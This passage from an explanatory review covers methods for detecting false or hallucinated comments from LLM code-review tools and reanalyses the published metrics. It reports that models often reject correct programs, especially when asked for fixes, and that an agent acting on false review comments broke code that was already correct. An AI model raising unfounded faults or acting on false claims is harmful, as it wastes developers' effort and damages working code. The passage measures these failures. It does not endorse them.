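The summary of *HalluJudge* gives the F1 of 0.85 alongside an average cost of $0.009 per comment, but that cost is for direct assessment with Gemini 3, which scored 0.82. Tree of thoughts cost about half a cent more per comment. Atlassian's tool writes more than 40,000 comments a month, and checking 40,000 would cost roughly $360 with direct assessment or $560 with tree of thoughts, both of which are cheap compared with a developer's time.

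The best judge's F1 and recall, both 0.85, are probably averages over hallucinated and sound comments. A recall of 0.85 is impossible on the 32 hallucinated comments alone, because finding 27 of them gives 0.84 and finding 28 gives 0.88. If the average weights each group by its size, a judge that never flagged anything would still get an F1 of 0.68.

### What a thumbs-up measures

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared the judge with developers' reactions to 557 comments, of which 370 had a thumbs-up. Using direct assessment with Gemini 3, the judge passed 65 percent of the comments that had a thumbs-up, and 69 percent of the comments it passed had one. They report the average of these two figures, 67 percent, as the alignment.

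A judge that passed every comment would score 66 and 100 percent on these measures, an average of 83. The published figures imply that HalluJudge flagged about 42 percent of the comments developers disliked and 35 percent of those they liked, so its verdicts were only weakly related to developers' preferences.

This doesn't show that the verdicts on grounding were wrong. A developer may approve a comment out of politeness, reject an accurate one over taste, or be too busy to check a plausible warning before approving it. A correct warning about another file deserves a thumbs-up but fails a test based on the diff alone. Human annotations like those on the 143 comments are better evidence, though there are few of them.

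### Filters trained on developers' feedback

At the company Yu and colleagues studied, developers accept, reject or ignore each review comment, and under deadline pressure they ignore many good ones. This makes their responses unreliable as labels of comment quality. *ConceptRM* is a method for cleaning these labels before using them to train a filter.

The researchers trained six models to separate good comments from bad. All six learned from rejected comments as bad examples and accepted comments as good ones, but the good examples also included ignored comments in different amounts, from none to half. The more ignored comments a model was trained on, the less likely it was to block a comment. The researchers then used a small set of expert labels to find the combination of models that blocked the most poor comments for each good one lost. They relabelled all the data with that combination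 and trained the final filter on the result.

The table shows results on 1,000 comments on open-source projects, half of them good.

| Filter | Poor comments blocked | Good comments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, prompt only | 71.0% | 46.4% |
| Trained on uncleaned feedback | 78.0% | 39.2% |
| *ConceptRM*, majority vote | 56.8% | 18.0% |
| *ConceptRM*, unanimous vote | 42.4% | 9.6% |

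The unanimous version blocked 4.4 poor comments for every good one, but only because the test had equal numbers of each. If one comment in five were poor, the same filter would block about 8 poor comments and 8 good ones in every 100. "Poor" also includes trivial suggestions not worth the effort of carrying out, so these figures don't measure how well the filter detects hallucinations. With 100 expert labels, the unanimous vote relabelled about 70 percent of the developers' rejections as acceptable. Either developers reject many sound comments or the cleaning is too lenient, and the transition counts aren't enough to tell which.

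A team that looks only at the quality of the remaining comments may overrate a tool that finds few important problems. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested review tools on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known defect. LLM judges rated 78 percent of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, but the tool found only 8.1 percent of the defects. The best systems found about a third.

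### Access to the whole repository

Giving the checker access to the repository should help with claims that depend on other files. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with human-written comments, letting models search the project's files before deciding whether a comment was technically correct.

Claude Opus 5 caught 11.5 percent of the incorrect review comments, and GLM-5.3, the best of the general models, caught 20.8 percent. Sentinel, a smaller model that Pan and colleagues trained to gather evidence, caught 37.7 percent. All three approved nearly 99 percent of the correct comments.

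The researchers made most of the incorrect comments by altering correct ones, for example by changing "These imports are not used" to "These imports are used" or by attaching a comment to the wrong place. Sentinel had trained on the same kinds of alteration, so some of its lead may come from recognising them, as with the detectors that did well on planted errors in summaries. Still, access to the files was clearly not enough for the general models.

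A checker can also look at the wrong version of a file. Once during training, Sentinel nearly rejected the comment "Unused import" because it searched the old version of the file, which didn't contain the import that the pull request added. Sentinel needed to read the diff together with the repository.

### Requiring line references

A tool can require every comment to quote the lines it concerns, which has the same benefits and limits as quoting any supplied text. Searching the code for the quoted lines would catch the reference to `orderPathKey` but not the SQL warning, which could accurately quote the line with `getUserId()`. A reader, however, would see at once that this line contains no query. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly notes that explanations in general rarely improved people's decisions unless they helped people verify the answer.

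Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met their requirements. The models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version. That prompt also told the models to refer to particular lines, but the experiment didn't test this instruction separately. Asking for line references may therefore be harmless, and the request for a fix may be what encourages models to find fault.

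### Testing an alleged defect

A program can test the predictions in some comments. If the SQL warning is right, a specially written user ID should change the database query. A test can check the claim that a function crashes on an empty list by calling the function with one.

Jin and Chen use the model's proposed fix to check its complaint. Their filter runs the same tests on the original code and the revised code. If the original passes, that is evidence against the complaint, and if the revised code fails, the fix is wrong. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of historical bugs, uses the same reasoning to check its own records. An auditing model can run a test written for the later repair on the earlier code, and a pass is direct evidence that the alleged bug was absent.

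A failed test is harder to interpret, because the test itself may be wrong. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) reports that engineers manually examined 600 alarms from automatically generated tests to find patterns in the false ones. When an alarm looked real, they asked the author of the change about it. A test of the page-loading comment could be wrong if it used a simulated server that always reports another page. The program would then loop forever and appear to confirm the defect, although the real server would stop reporting new pages.

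*CIVER* (Song, Haque et al., 2026) trains a model to judge whether a code change would make a review comment invalid. If a comment says that a check for missing values is absent, adding the check should make the comment invalid, but editing an unrelated function should not. If the code already had the check, the comment was never valid. On one benchmark, CIVER reduced false positives from 2.14 to 1.65 per pull request. The total number of comments fell by 1.6 per pull request, so fewer than a third of those removed were false positives. Some of the rest may have been duplicates, which CIVER also removes.

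False comments matter more when another program acts on them. A developer can dismiss a false warning with a one-line reply, but a coding agent may follow it and change code that was already correct. Song and colleagues gave an agent 121 issues to repair. It succeeded on 61 percent without a review, 93 percent with accurate comments and 53 percent with false ones. The drop from 61 to 53 percent is about ten issues, so part of it may be chance.
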